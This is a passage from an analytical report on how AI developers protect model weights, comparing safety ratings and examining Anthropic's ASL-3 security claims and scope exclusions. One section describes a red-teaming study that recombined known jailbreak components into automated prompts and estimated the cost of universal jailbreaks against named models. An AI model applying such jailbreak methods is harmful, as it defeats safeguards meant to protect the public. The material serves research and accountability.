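The request for attempts is useful because the companies hold the records, while Gladstone's sources could offer only fragments. But a company can report only the attempts it detected, so one that lists dozens may have better monitoring than one that lists none. The question about security measures would help show whether a longer list reflects better monitoring or more attempts. Khanna could not compel the companies to reply because his party was in the minority in the House. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately responded to Reuters.

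## Security in independent safety ratings

Khanna asked five companies for records that only they hold. The organisations that publish safety ratings work without such records. They read what companies publish, sometimes send them a questionnaire, and turn the results into letter grades or percentages. The protection of weights is a small part of these ratings, and the people behind the broadest one say they can't assess it, so a C+ is a poor guide to how well a company guards its weights.

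### The AI Safety Index

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine developers on their safety practices. The Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published this Summer 2026 edition, the fourth in the series, in July. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, each a specific question such as how good a company's whistleblowing policy is. They sorted the indicators into six domains: risk assessment (six indicators), current harms (nine), safety frameworks (four), preparation for extreme risks from future systems (four), governance and accountability (four), and information sharing (ten).

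Most of the evidence was public. To fill gaps, the Institute sent out a 35-question survey in April about whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. xAI failed to reply for the first time since the Index began.

The reviewers included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, David Krueger, a founding research director at the UK AI Security Institute, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. The Future of Life Institute introduced none of the seven as a specialist in information security. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in the domains they knew, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The Future of Life Institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain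 and then averaged the six domain scores. It kept individual reviewers' grades confidential.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Winter 2025 grade | Safety frameworks domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
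| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

The Institute's table gives OpenAI a C, but the accompanying text gives it a C+. The table is probably right, because OpenAI's score was 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+ and the Institute evidently doesn't round up. It gave Anthropic a C+ for a score of 2.66, which is much closer to a B- (2.7).

Four companies have dropped a grade or more since the previous edition, published in December 2025, and only Meta has improved. The Institute kept 35 indicators and added two, on safety incidents and on military use of AI, so the two editions are fairly comparable. But the changes in grade do not show whether weights have become easier to steal. The reviewers faulted xAI for thin testing and for reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of minors. They criticised OpenAI for, among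 other things, letting its leadership overrule its safety advisers. None of their published comments on the four companies concerns the theft of weights.

### Where weights enter the Index

The Institute lists "cybersecurity investments to protect model weights" among the critical practices it can't assess, because companies rarely disclose them. It looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, but a company may test thoroughly whether its model could help someone hack a bank and still keep that model on a badly guarded server.

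Weights do come into one of the 37 indicators. This indicator, called "risk treatment", belongs to the safety frameworks domain and covers three kinds of protection: containment, which means control over access to the models, safeguards against misuse, and evidence that the models themselves are safe. It also covers whether the company keeps checking that these protections work. The Institute gave the reviewers a summary of each company's policy next to the matching passages of the EU's code of practice for AI developers. The code asks a developer to name the attackers it means to stop, to harden the interfaces through which staff reach unreleased weights, and to guard against insiders. Those requirements resemble RAND's list for SL3, so the reviewers had a reasonable yardstick, but the summaries gave them little to measure:

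- Google recommends "SL2+" for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking or manipulation, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.
- Anthropic undertakes to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.
- OpenAI requires security controls once a model reaches the "High" level of capability. The summary doesn't describe them.
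- The mitigations listed for Meta and xAI are mostly refusals, filters and monitoring, which act on users and not on thieves.
- Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba have no frameworks of their own. They signed an industry pledge that includes encrypting operational data and controlling access to it.
- Mistral has no framework either, but it signed the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which mention robust security controls for unreleased weights.

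All of these are statements of what a company intends or requires. Google's entry is the most useful to an outsider because it gives a security level, and the panel judged that Google had mapped its levels soundly onto RAND's scale. Google still ranked behind Anthropic and OpenAI in the safety frameworks domain because reviewers found it unclear who at the company could halt a release and saw no provision for audits. The safety frameworks grade is therefore not a ranking of the companies by security, though it is the grade most closely related to it.

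Other indicators have little bearing on how well companies protect their weights. One covers whether companies pay outsiders to report flaws in how a model behaves. Another covers whether a provider stops people from removing a model's safeguards by training it further. A provider can enforce this on its own service, but hardly on a thief with a private copy. The new indicator on safety incidents could in principle include a theft that became public. In the Winter 2025 edition, the "Security" entries in the Future of Life Institute's notes on outside testing record whether a company stores testers' prompts, so they concern the protection of testers' data.

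Weight security has no grade of its own, so the overall grade mostly reflects how openly a company reports on its work, how detailed its policies are, how its models behave and how it is run. Answering the Institute's survey is one of the indicators and earns a company credit, while undisclosed decoy systems or insider monitoring do not.

### SaferAI's containment scores

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, does score security separately. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Google's 38 percent for "key control indicators" comes from this study. On SaferAI's scale, 0 percent means that a framework doesn't mention the point and 100 percent means exemplary practice, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). An earlier version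 of the ratings used a five-point scale, and no company came close to the "strong" grade above 4, according to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, the post that introduced that scale.

One group of criteria, "containment measures", covers the protections themselves. The raters looked for a precise description of the measures, proof that they are sufficient, and outside verification. Amazon scored highest, at 74 percent, because its framework devotes nearly three pages to security, names its encryption standards and explains how it uses formal methods (mathematical proofs about software) to check some of its controls. Microsoft scored 49 percent. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40 percent because both described their protections in detail for one tier of models but only loosely for the tier above. Meta scored 10 percent, and xAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 0.

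xAI's framework states only that the company has "implemented appropriate information security standards", according to Stelling and colleagues. The company scored nothing because the raters were marking detail.

A separate set of criteria, part of the key control indicators, covers containment thresholds. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, got the highest score, 90 percent, for its written thresholds. One level of its framework requires that even state-sponsored thieves be "highly unlikely" to obtain the weights. That corresponds to SL4 or higher on RAND's scale, which few analysts think any leading developer has reached. OpenAI scored 10 percent because it declined to define what would count as sufficient. These scores rate written goals and don't measure which company's weights are harder to steal. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.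 That doesn't mean they inflated the score, but G42 knew unusually well what the raters were looking for.

The study's most useful finding for weight security may be that most companies did little to show that their containment measures were good enough. Eight of the twelve scored 10 percent or less on this, and Amazon scored highest, at 50 percent. Only Anthropic and OpenAI referred to any outside verification, and each scored 25 percent for it.

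The Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, though its own reviewers did the grading. When both ratings put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, their agreement therefore rests partly on the same evidence. The two ratings differ in places. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21 percent overall) just above Google DeepMind (20 percent), because Meta's framework spells out its threat scenarios and Google's relies on phrases like "if deemed necessary".

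### How much security moves the total

OpenAI's numbers show how little a security item weighs in either rating. In SaferAI's scheme, containment measures make up 35 percent of the score for mitigation, which is half of the score for risk treatment, which in turn is a quarter of the total. Their share of the total is

0.35 × 0.50 × 0.25 ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 percent.

OpenAI scored 33 percent overall and 40 percent for containment, so containment contributes about 1.8 of its 33 points. The containment thresholds count for another 1.7 percent of the total, and OpenAI earned almost no points on them.

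The Institute has no fixed scoring weights, so estimating containment's share of its overall score requires assumptions. If a reviewer counts the four indicators in the safety frameworks domain equally and treats containment as one third of risk treatment, containment makes up 1/72 of the overall score (1/3 × 1/4 × 1/6). This example also assumes that the reviewers would have given OpenAI a C for containment alone.

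| OpenAI's containment | AI Safety Index | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| As assessed (for the Index, assumed to be a C) | 2.28 (C) | 33% |
| Falls to the lowest mark | 2.25 (C) | 31% |
| Rises to the highest mark | 2.31 (C+) | 36% |

If OpenAI removed everything about containment measures from its framework, it would still rank second of the twelve companies SaferAI rated, because G42, in third place, has 24 percent. OpenAI's grade in the Index would also stay the same. Full marks would raise that grade only because it is just below a grade boundary. Amazon scored nearly twice as high as OpenAI on containment, but its overall score was 18 percent, the median.

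A rating of overall safety can reasonably give security a small share of the score, since theft of model weights is one danger among many. Readers concerned about theft will find the score for the security item more useful than the total.

### AI Lab Watch and an older rating

Zach Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of what AI companies do for safety, largely by himself from public information. Stein-Perlman (2025) weighted each criterion by its importance and by how much signal it gives. This is sensible for a scorecard, but it makes the security of model weights count for less, because that security gives very little public signal despite mattering a great deal. He called the scores and criterion weights "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed the words more than the numbers. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post announcing the current version,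 he repeated that he didn't feel great about the numbers. When a reader asked why the site had so many of them, one reply was that they were much better than nothing.

Stelling and colleagues quote AI Lab Watch's overall scores for Google DeepMind (20 percent) and Meta (5 percent). Those totals cover all of Stein-Perlman's categories, so they aren't security scores. He discusses security more specifically in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, which compares the companies' claims. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated the scorecard on 15 September 2025, so it predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy and the company's August 2026 admission about insiders and states.

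An earlier rating, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, scored companies' published policies and included a section called "Security controls including securing model weights". Meta, which scored 48 percent overall, lost many of its points in that section. The Centre linked this to the argument over open models, whose weights anyone may download.

Meta's low mark shows a difficulty with grading companies on security. A low score may reflect a company's decision to publish its weights, which then need no protection from theft, rather than a weak defence. The same company may guard its unreleased models closely. Several developers in the AI Safety Index, including DeepSeek and Mistral, have published the weights of major models, and a single security grade would have to treat those models separately from the ones they keep private.

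### Resistance to misuse is a separate matter

In July 2026 FAR.AI, the Berkeley nonprofit that published Thiergart's talk, launched the AI Security Leaderboard. It ranks models by how much it costs to make them help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. It does not rank companies by how well they protect themselves, as its name suggests.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how researchers tested four models against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. They broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote a program to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against the models under identical conditions. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and they estimated how much an attacker using their tools would have to spend to find one.

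| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; over $14,000 if one exists |

FAR.AI called these figures optimistic because they assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The researchers also kept some attacks out of the test. FAR.AI had worked with one of the developers before, as one of the outside groups that tested GPT-5's safeguards for OpenAI, according to the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 notes.

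The $14,000 is the cost of misusing Claude or GPT through ordinary access. RAND's budgets, including the $10,000 for an OC2 attacker, are for breaking into the company, so comparing the two amounts doesn't show that Anthropic and OpenAI can hold off such an attacker. Someone who steals the weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can avoid or remove the safeguards on their own copy.

A company can also do well on one kind of protection and badly on the other. Google's model was one of the two that were easily broken, while Dean guessed that Google guarded its weights better than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Anthropic's model held up, but a month later the company conceded that its defences against state hackers were insufficient. xAI did badly on both the leaderboard and SaferAI's containment criteria, so a company that neglects one kind of protection may tend to neglect the other, though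 four models are too few to tell.

The results do affect what is at stake in a theft. If jailbreaking a model costs $24, criminals who want its help with hacking have little reason to steal it. The harder a model is to misuse through the public service, the more valuable its weights are to someone who wants an unrestricted version, so companies with strong safeguards also need strong weight security.

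### Silence and insecurity

Raters who rely on published documents can't tell whether a company that discloses little protects its weights well or badly. Stelling and colleagues write that without independent auditing, outsiders can't distinguish companies with good practices and sparse documents from those with good documents and poor follow-through. Naver could therefore have excellent security despite scoring 0 percent for containment.

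A company's silence about its security is strong evidence of weak protection only if poorly protected companies are much more likely to stay silent than well-protected ones. Suppose that half of all developers are well protected, and that 60 percent of those publish details of their security, compared with 40 percent of the rest. A silent company then has a 40 percent chance of being well protected, compared with 50 percent for developers overall. Well-protected companies may even be more likely to stay silent, since those with good security staff may be the most reluctant to describe their defences.

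Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly, so a low score counts against a company's framework whatever the company does internally. That is a fair answer if the aim is accountability, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the weights are safe.

Companies also sometimes break their published promises. xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had promised in its framework, and the Institute concedes that it must assume official reports are truthful. Legal penalties could make promises more reliable. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, which gives Amazon's three pages on encryption more weight than they would otherwise have. The law also gives companies a reason to write less, since a vague promise is harder to break, while raters who reward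 detail encourage them to write more.

Only two of the twelve companies SaferAI rated mention outside verification of their containment in their frameworks, and neither scored above 25 percent for it. This is some evidence that few of them had arranged such verification. Silence about security controls is weaker evidence that they are missing, because a company that explains its network configuration may help an attacker. Reporting that a named firm had inspected its containment and found it adequate would reveal almost nothing, and the company would have a strong commercial reason to do so.

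## Anthropic's claim to meet ASL-3, and similar claims

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. Outsiders can test this claim in a way they can't test most companies' claims, because Anthropic published lists of the attackers it did and didn't mean to stop.

### Which attackers ASL-3 covers

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to tie the protections for a model to what the model can do. ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 begins with models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that Opus 4 could do this but couldn't rule it out, so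 it applied ASL-3 as a precaution.

ASL-3 has one part on misuse by customers and another on theft of the weights. To meet the second, Anthropic has to judge itself "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic defines its own levels, though their numbering resembles RAND's. The table compares the scope of ASL-3, as revised eight days before the announcement, with RAND's definition of SL3.

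| Attacker | ASL-3 security standard | RAND's SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist groups | Covered | Covered up to OC3 |
| Corporate espionage teams | Covered | Covered up to OC3 |
| Employees with no access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | Excluded | Covered |
| Insiders working for a state | Excluded | Above SL3 when the state runs the operation |
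| State hackers using broad, untargeted methods | Covered | Covered only up to OC3 |
| State programmes that single out Anthropic | Excluded | Above SL3 |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | Excluded | Above SL3 |

The fourth row matters most. Anthropic calls these employees "sophisticated insiders", but the definition depends on access, not skill. A junior researcher who can request an hour on a server that holds the weights is a sophisticated insider, while a marketing employee with expert hacking skills is a basic one. The engineers in Saunders's testimony, who could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls, would be basic insiders if they had no permission to use the systems. ASL-3 would then require a defence against them, but not against a colleague who had permission.

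A company could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3, because ASL-3 leaves out the insiders who make SL3 hard to reach. If Anthropic's claim is true, it is evidence of something like SL3 protection against outsiders.

### What Anthropic published as evidence

Anthropic said it had added more than 100 controls and described a few of them. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company devices run only approved programs. Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviewers, and Claude helps check the routine ones. Decoy systems are meant to attract intruders.

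Anthropic considered only the egress limits unusual, and called them preliminary. It expected "over time" to set them low enough that a thief would struggle to copy the weights before anyone noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low in May 2025. Dean treated such a limit as the main technical step to level 3, so by his test Anthropic probably hadn't taken that step yet.

To its credit, the company also listed work still to do, including "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". An exception to a rule about weights is the kind of opening RAND worried about, and Anthropic didn't say how many exceptions there were or whether any concerned the weights.

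Anthropic also expected that ASL-3 would require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or related jobs, and it reported 5.2 percent. This is just within the expected range, but it is weak evidence of security because it measures effort rather than results.

According to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic planned in October 2024 to give researchers tools that let them work "without direct access to model weights", and to end standing high-level access to the weights. The two-person rule with expiring permissions does the second. The May 2025 report doesn't mention the research tools, though they may exist, since Anthropic said its list of measures was incomplete. The omission is unfortunate because RAND asked for hardened interfaces at SL3, and because such interfaces bear directly on Dean's assumption that 1,000 people could interact with the weights.

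### The change of 14 May 2025

Until 14 May 2025, the ASL-3 standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that day, excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Anthropic described the change as a "minor revision" to a footnote.

Anthropic gave two reasons in the changelog. For weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than theft. It thought the few employees able to steal a model wouldn't change the risk much. The other capability that requires ASL-3 security is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. For that capability, the company was worried about sabotage by the AI system itself, which doesn't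 depend on anyone stealing the weights.

The argument about weapons relies on the number of possible thieves, which is a poor guide to the number of eventual users because one employee who steals a model and posts it online gives it to everybody. The argument does hold for a thief who keeps the copy, as most thieves with a commercial motive probably would. The argument about research is weaker. A model that can replace junior researchers would be worth a great deal to a rival, and the company's own policy called for protection against state-level thieves at the next research threshold. Anthropic in effect decided that theft would start to matter somewhere between those two levels of capability.

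AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's project, called the exception "dubious" in a post on companies' security plans. The exception likely covers many employees, and many outside attackers can hack an employee, so a company that can't stop its insiders also can't stop many of the criminals it says it can.

This is right but incomplete. Anthropic's standard does cover a gang that hijacks an employee's laptop, but a hijacked account is less useful to an attacker than a willing employee. The gang also needs the physical key, a believable reason for the request and approval from a colleague, who may ask the employee about it in person. An insider has the key, knows which reasons sound normal and may know who approves requests without reading them. So Anthropic could be well protected against hijacked accounts but badly protected against the employees who own them. That depends on how carefully colleagues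 check requests, which nobody outside the company can see.

AI Lab Watch also wrote that Anthropic made the change "presumably" because it couldn't meet the old standard. The timing supports this, since a company that already met the tougher version would have had little reason to relax it eight days before relying on it. Staff may instead have reread the policy closely because it was about to bind them and found a requirement they thought pointless. Even then, they most likely removed it because meeting it would have been a burden. AI Lab Watch's guess is probably correct, but it doesn't show that Anthropic ever broke the policy.

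### Staff of cloud providers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude from their own data centres, so its weights are held outside Anthropic's buildings. Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there in November 2025 that this probably violated Anthropic's policy.

His argument has four steps. Anthropic says it is highly protected against corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for its partners' teams. Copies of the weights sit in many of the partners' ordinary data centres. A senior executive at a partner could order a team to get at the machines, and the team could alter access logs or redirect traffic to hide its work. A competent team with unlimited physical access could read the weights out of a machine's memory. To support the last step, he cited a paper in which Anthropic set out what data centres would need to prevent this, and he wrote that most of it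 was not yet standard practice.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all the environments where it runs its models, including cloud providers, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. When Habryka followed up, Clinton answered that the May change to the policy addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed. He took "insiders" to include people at partner companies with authorised access, so he considered an executive at a cloud provider a sophisticated insider and therefore out of scope. He also doubted that such companies had teams for stealing from their partners.

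The standard's wording supports Habryka's reading. The footnote that defines basic and sophisticated insiders relies on the term "internal employees", and a Google executive isn't an internal employee of Anthropic. The standard also separately requires Anthropic to document how its models meet the same criteria in partners' environments. If partners' staff counted as insiders, the list of covered attackers would have needed to leave out "corporate espionage teams", which readers could take to include them, or at least make an exception for them.

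Karnofsky then conceded that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, while the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights". After asking around, he still didn't know why. Habryka estimated that the broad reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others he had asked had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access. If one applies Dean's rate of 0.5 percent to Habryka's numbers, the chance that at least one person in the excluded group is compromised is between 22 and 39 percent for the small group and practically 100 percent for the large one. Dean's rate may not apply to data-centre staff at all, but the footnote's wording makes a large difference to what the claim means.

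The narrow reading also brings back the question it was meant to settle. If only people with authorised access count as sophisticated insiders, then a data-centre manager without that access who steals the weights is an ordinary member of an espionage team, and the standard covers him. Habryka made this point, and the two didn't resolve the question.

Anthropic has the better case on motive. Habryka himself estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year, and compared such an attempt to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which few would have predicted either. Others in the discussion thought even that estimate far too high, given the criminal penalties. But motive doesn't affect compliance, because Anthropic's claim to be highly protected against certain attackers is about what happens if they try.

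The dispute is therefore about whether physical access to the hardware is enough to steal model weights. One commenter described Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed so that Amazon's own staff can't reach customers' data, and said that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed it and found no gaps that undermined Amazon's claims. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a very long record of success. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard supports his point, since Thiergart and colleagues wrote there that commercial designs for protecting memory aren't meant to resist physical attack. A review of Nitro also wouldn't show whether Google's or Microsoft's machines are secure.

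Anthropic was probably not meeting the literal wording of its standard in November 2025, though the danger from this gap was small. It is more worrying that six months after Anthropic announced that it met the standard, a person helping to shape the policy couldn't explain who one of its main exclusions applied to. If people at Anthropic read the scope differently, it isn't clear what they had checked. Karnofsky promised to push for clearer wording in the next version.

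### Whether anyone outside has checked

No outside body appears to have published a finding that Anthropic meets the ASL-3 security standard. The standard requires Anthropic to "develop plans" for audits and to share the results with its management. Anthropic expects the audits to include simulated attacks by outside experts, but it doesn't have to publish any of the findings.

Anthropic reported that outside auditors had reviewed its early design for the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but it didn't name the auditors or publish what they wrote. A design review can't show whether the finished controls work. The company also holds several general certificates, including ISO 27001 for managing information security and SOC 2 Type 2, for which an auditor tests controls over several months. These certificates required outside audits, but they are common among software companies,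 and none of them tests whether a crime syndicate could steal a 2-terabyte file of model weights.

The 2025 policy also provides for a yearly third-party review, but Anthropic specified that the reviewer would look at whether the company followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the right executive signed the safeguards report without checking whether the report was correct.

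### ASL-3 under the 2026 policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July. The rewrite kept the ASL-3 protections. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts them among the commitments Anthropic makes regardless of what its competitors do.

Anthropic's commitment has changed a little since 2025, when the company had to be highly protected against a list of attackers. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to "maintain or improve on" a set of protections, described as safeguards against misuse plus "a number of noteworthy security controls". Anthropic may change the details as long as the result is equally robust. This is in one way an improvement, because an outsider can check whether a control still exists more easily than whether attackers would fail. But a company that keeps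 every control it had in May 2025 will still become less protected if attackers get better.

Anthropic now also publishes recommendations for the whole industry alongside its own plans. For models that help novices with known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft", which is nearly the wording it once used for ASL-2. Karnofsky had argued in the exchange with Habryka that stopping most opportunistic attackers was enough for such models. Anthropic's own protections are supposed to go further, but the recommendation means that the company no longer regards ASL-3 security as necessary at the capability level that triggered it.

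Above that level, Anthropic recommends more security than it commits to. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research, it thinks developers need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". For the weapons case, it commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. For automated research, it lists ambitious security research projects and thorough logging of its AI development, which it would search for insider threats, among other things. In 2025 Anthropic said that a model able to speed up AI progress dramatically would require ASL-4 security, meaning protection from theft by states. That requirement is now a recommendation, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It promises to delay development if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will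 soon have one.

At the top of the scale, for automated research, the recommendation also covers malicious staff with the highest access, up to and including the chief executive. Companies need not treat rivals as threats to their weights, however, if they all belong to a credible industry-wide safety regime. Such a regime would remove Habryka's scenario by agreement, but none existed when he wrote.

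Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that its measures fall short against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers. This doesn't contradict its May 2025 claim to meet ASL-3, because ASL-3 excludes both groups, but it does show how much the standard leaves out.

The new policy adds outside review of the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. A full review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which advises on the policy, can request one at other times. The reviewers see the report with very few redactions and comment on its reasoning. Anthropic must choose reviewers who know how to test models for dangerous abilities, which is a different skill from breaking into data centres, though the company may divide the work among specialists.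 Because they would be reading an account of the company's security, they could spot a bad argument but not a copy of the weights that the company had forgotten about.

### OpenAI's "High" standard and Google's recommended levels

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the twelve published frontier AI safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that all but Naver's include provisions for securing model weights. The three leading developers differ in how precisely they describe what they'll do to protect weights.

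| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry level | ASL-3 protections | "High" security standard | SL2+ |
| Top level | About SL4, recommended to the whole industry | "Critical" standard, to follow later when AI Lab Watch reviewed it | SL4 |
| Are the attackers named? | Yes, in the 2025 standard | No | Indirectly, through RAND's scale |
| When the company may do less | It won't meet the industry recommendations alone | If a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without similar safeguards | If other developers don't adopt similar protections |

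OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous capabilities into High, which significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical, which create a new kind of risk. As METR quotes it, OpenAI requires "appropriate security controls" for a High model during development and strong safeguards against misuse before release. That order is sensible because a thief can steal a model months before its release. For a Critical model, OpenAI also requires the safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

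The meaning of that sentence depends heavily on the word "appropriate". AI Lab Watch found reasonable themes in the High standard but thought it was too vague for anyone to easily tell whether a company met it, and guessed that it amounted to SL2 or slightly better. OpenAI doesn't say which attackers the standard covers. If a criminal gang stole its weights, the company could say it had never claimed to be safe from gangs, and if nobody stole them, it could say the standard worked. Habryka could criticize Anthropic's claim because Anthropic listed the attackers it covered, but critics can't challenge OpenAI in the same way.

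Google is more definite because it recommends RAND's security levels. AI Lab Watch objected that Google gave no details or other reasons to believe its plans, had no mechanism for holding itself to them, and kept stressing that they were only recommendations.

### How AI Lab Watch's criticisms have held up

The criticism of OpenAI still stands, since the Future of Life Institute's 2026 summary of the framework doesn't describe the High controls either. OpenAI had also promised to publicly summarise the findings of internal and independent security audits, but AI Lab Watch expected little from this because the company had ignored similar promises.

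Google has answered part of the objection. It raised its lowest level from SL2 to SL2+ in April 2026, and the Institute's reviewers accepted Google's mapping onto RAND's scale. But the plan does not provide for audits, so outsiders are no better able than in 2025 to tell whether Google is carrying it out.

AI Lab Watch doubted Anthropic's commitment to protect its weights against states, saying that without a plan it was not much better than "trust us". The doubt was justified, since Anthropic stopped making the commitment unilaterally within about a year. The company has since described more of its controls, and the February 2026 report that Bearman relied on includes SL4 measures. The criticism that its plans were opaque is now less fair, though the plans are also less ambitious.

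Like Aschenbrenner, AI Lab Watch argued that no developer would take on the burden of strong security alone. It added that each would suspect its rivals of cutting corners because none can prove its own security level. It asked companies to at least say what security would be right if competition weren't a factor, and to admit when they fell short. Anthropic's 2026 policy has a column for this, which lists about SL4 for AI that automates research. AI Lab Watch had expected an honest answer to be SL5.

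The same suspicion weakens the escape clause in OpenAI's framework, which is otherwise the most careful of the three. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after it has "rigorously" confirmed that a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and it must say so publicly and stay more protective than that competitor. For weights, this requires OpenAI to know how well another company guards its servers, which OpenAI can judge about as poorly as anyone else. Google's clause requires no such proof, and Google's adoption of the protections "may depend" on whether others adopt them.

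According to AI Lab Watch, a company can't quickly reach SL5 once it turns out to need it, because getting there in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. AI Lab Watch argued that developers would ideally already be preparing, starting with the work that AI won't speed up much. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched its exploratory security projects. If those are the start of that preparation, and AI Lab Watch is right about the cost of hurrying, Anthropic is unlikely to reach SL5 before 2028. Its chief executive has predicted that AI will probably be smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields by 2027.

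## What developers say about the limits of their own security

In two risk reports published in 2026, Anthropic stated which thieves its security programme doesn't aim to stop. Its rewritten policy requires these reports. It published the first in February and the second, which covers events up to 15 July, on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Other leading developers have said much less about who could steal their model weights.

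### What Anthropic concedes

In February, Anthropic wrote in its *Risk Report* (2026) that it protects its weights against most attackers who don't work for a state, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. As in its 2025 standard, it excluded sophisticated insiders, the staff who can get access to systems that process weights, from this claim. It also excluded states that can string together zero-days, software flaws unknown to the software's makers. It said that defending against either group would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

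The August wording is nearly the same, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets the higher bar.

This counts against Bearman's May 2026 estimate that frontier companies were at about SL3, because SL3 requires protection from insiders, although he relied partly on the same February report. His estimate could still be right for outside attackers.

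The line between outsiders and insiders is also less firm than Anthropic's list suggests. The company looked for weak points in six areas: employees' devices, suppliers, physical sites, cloud systems, ways to gain extra access rights, and ways to copy data out. Bribing staff isn't one of them, although RAND thought it likely to work for a crime syndicate at a company with only basic protections. Anthropic's scope includes corporate spies, but if they pay an engineer who works on the weights, the theft arguably falls outside that scope because the engineer is a sophisticated insider.

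Anthropic describes the excluded states in three ways in the February report. The chapter on chemical and biological weapons excludes all attackers "with nation-state backing". The definition of ASL-3 excludes state programmes that specifically target the company. The appendix on weight security mentions only states with abilities such as zero-day chains. If a foreign intelligence service sent fake login pages to Anthropic's staff, the first two definitions would exclude it, but the third arguably wouldn't, because the attack needs no zero-days. Anthropic would probably stop the attempt anyway, since the company requires physical security keys, which don't work on fake pages. But someone hired to test the company's claim would have to ask which definition to use.

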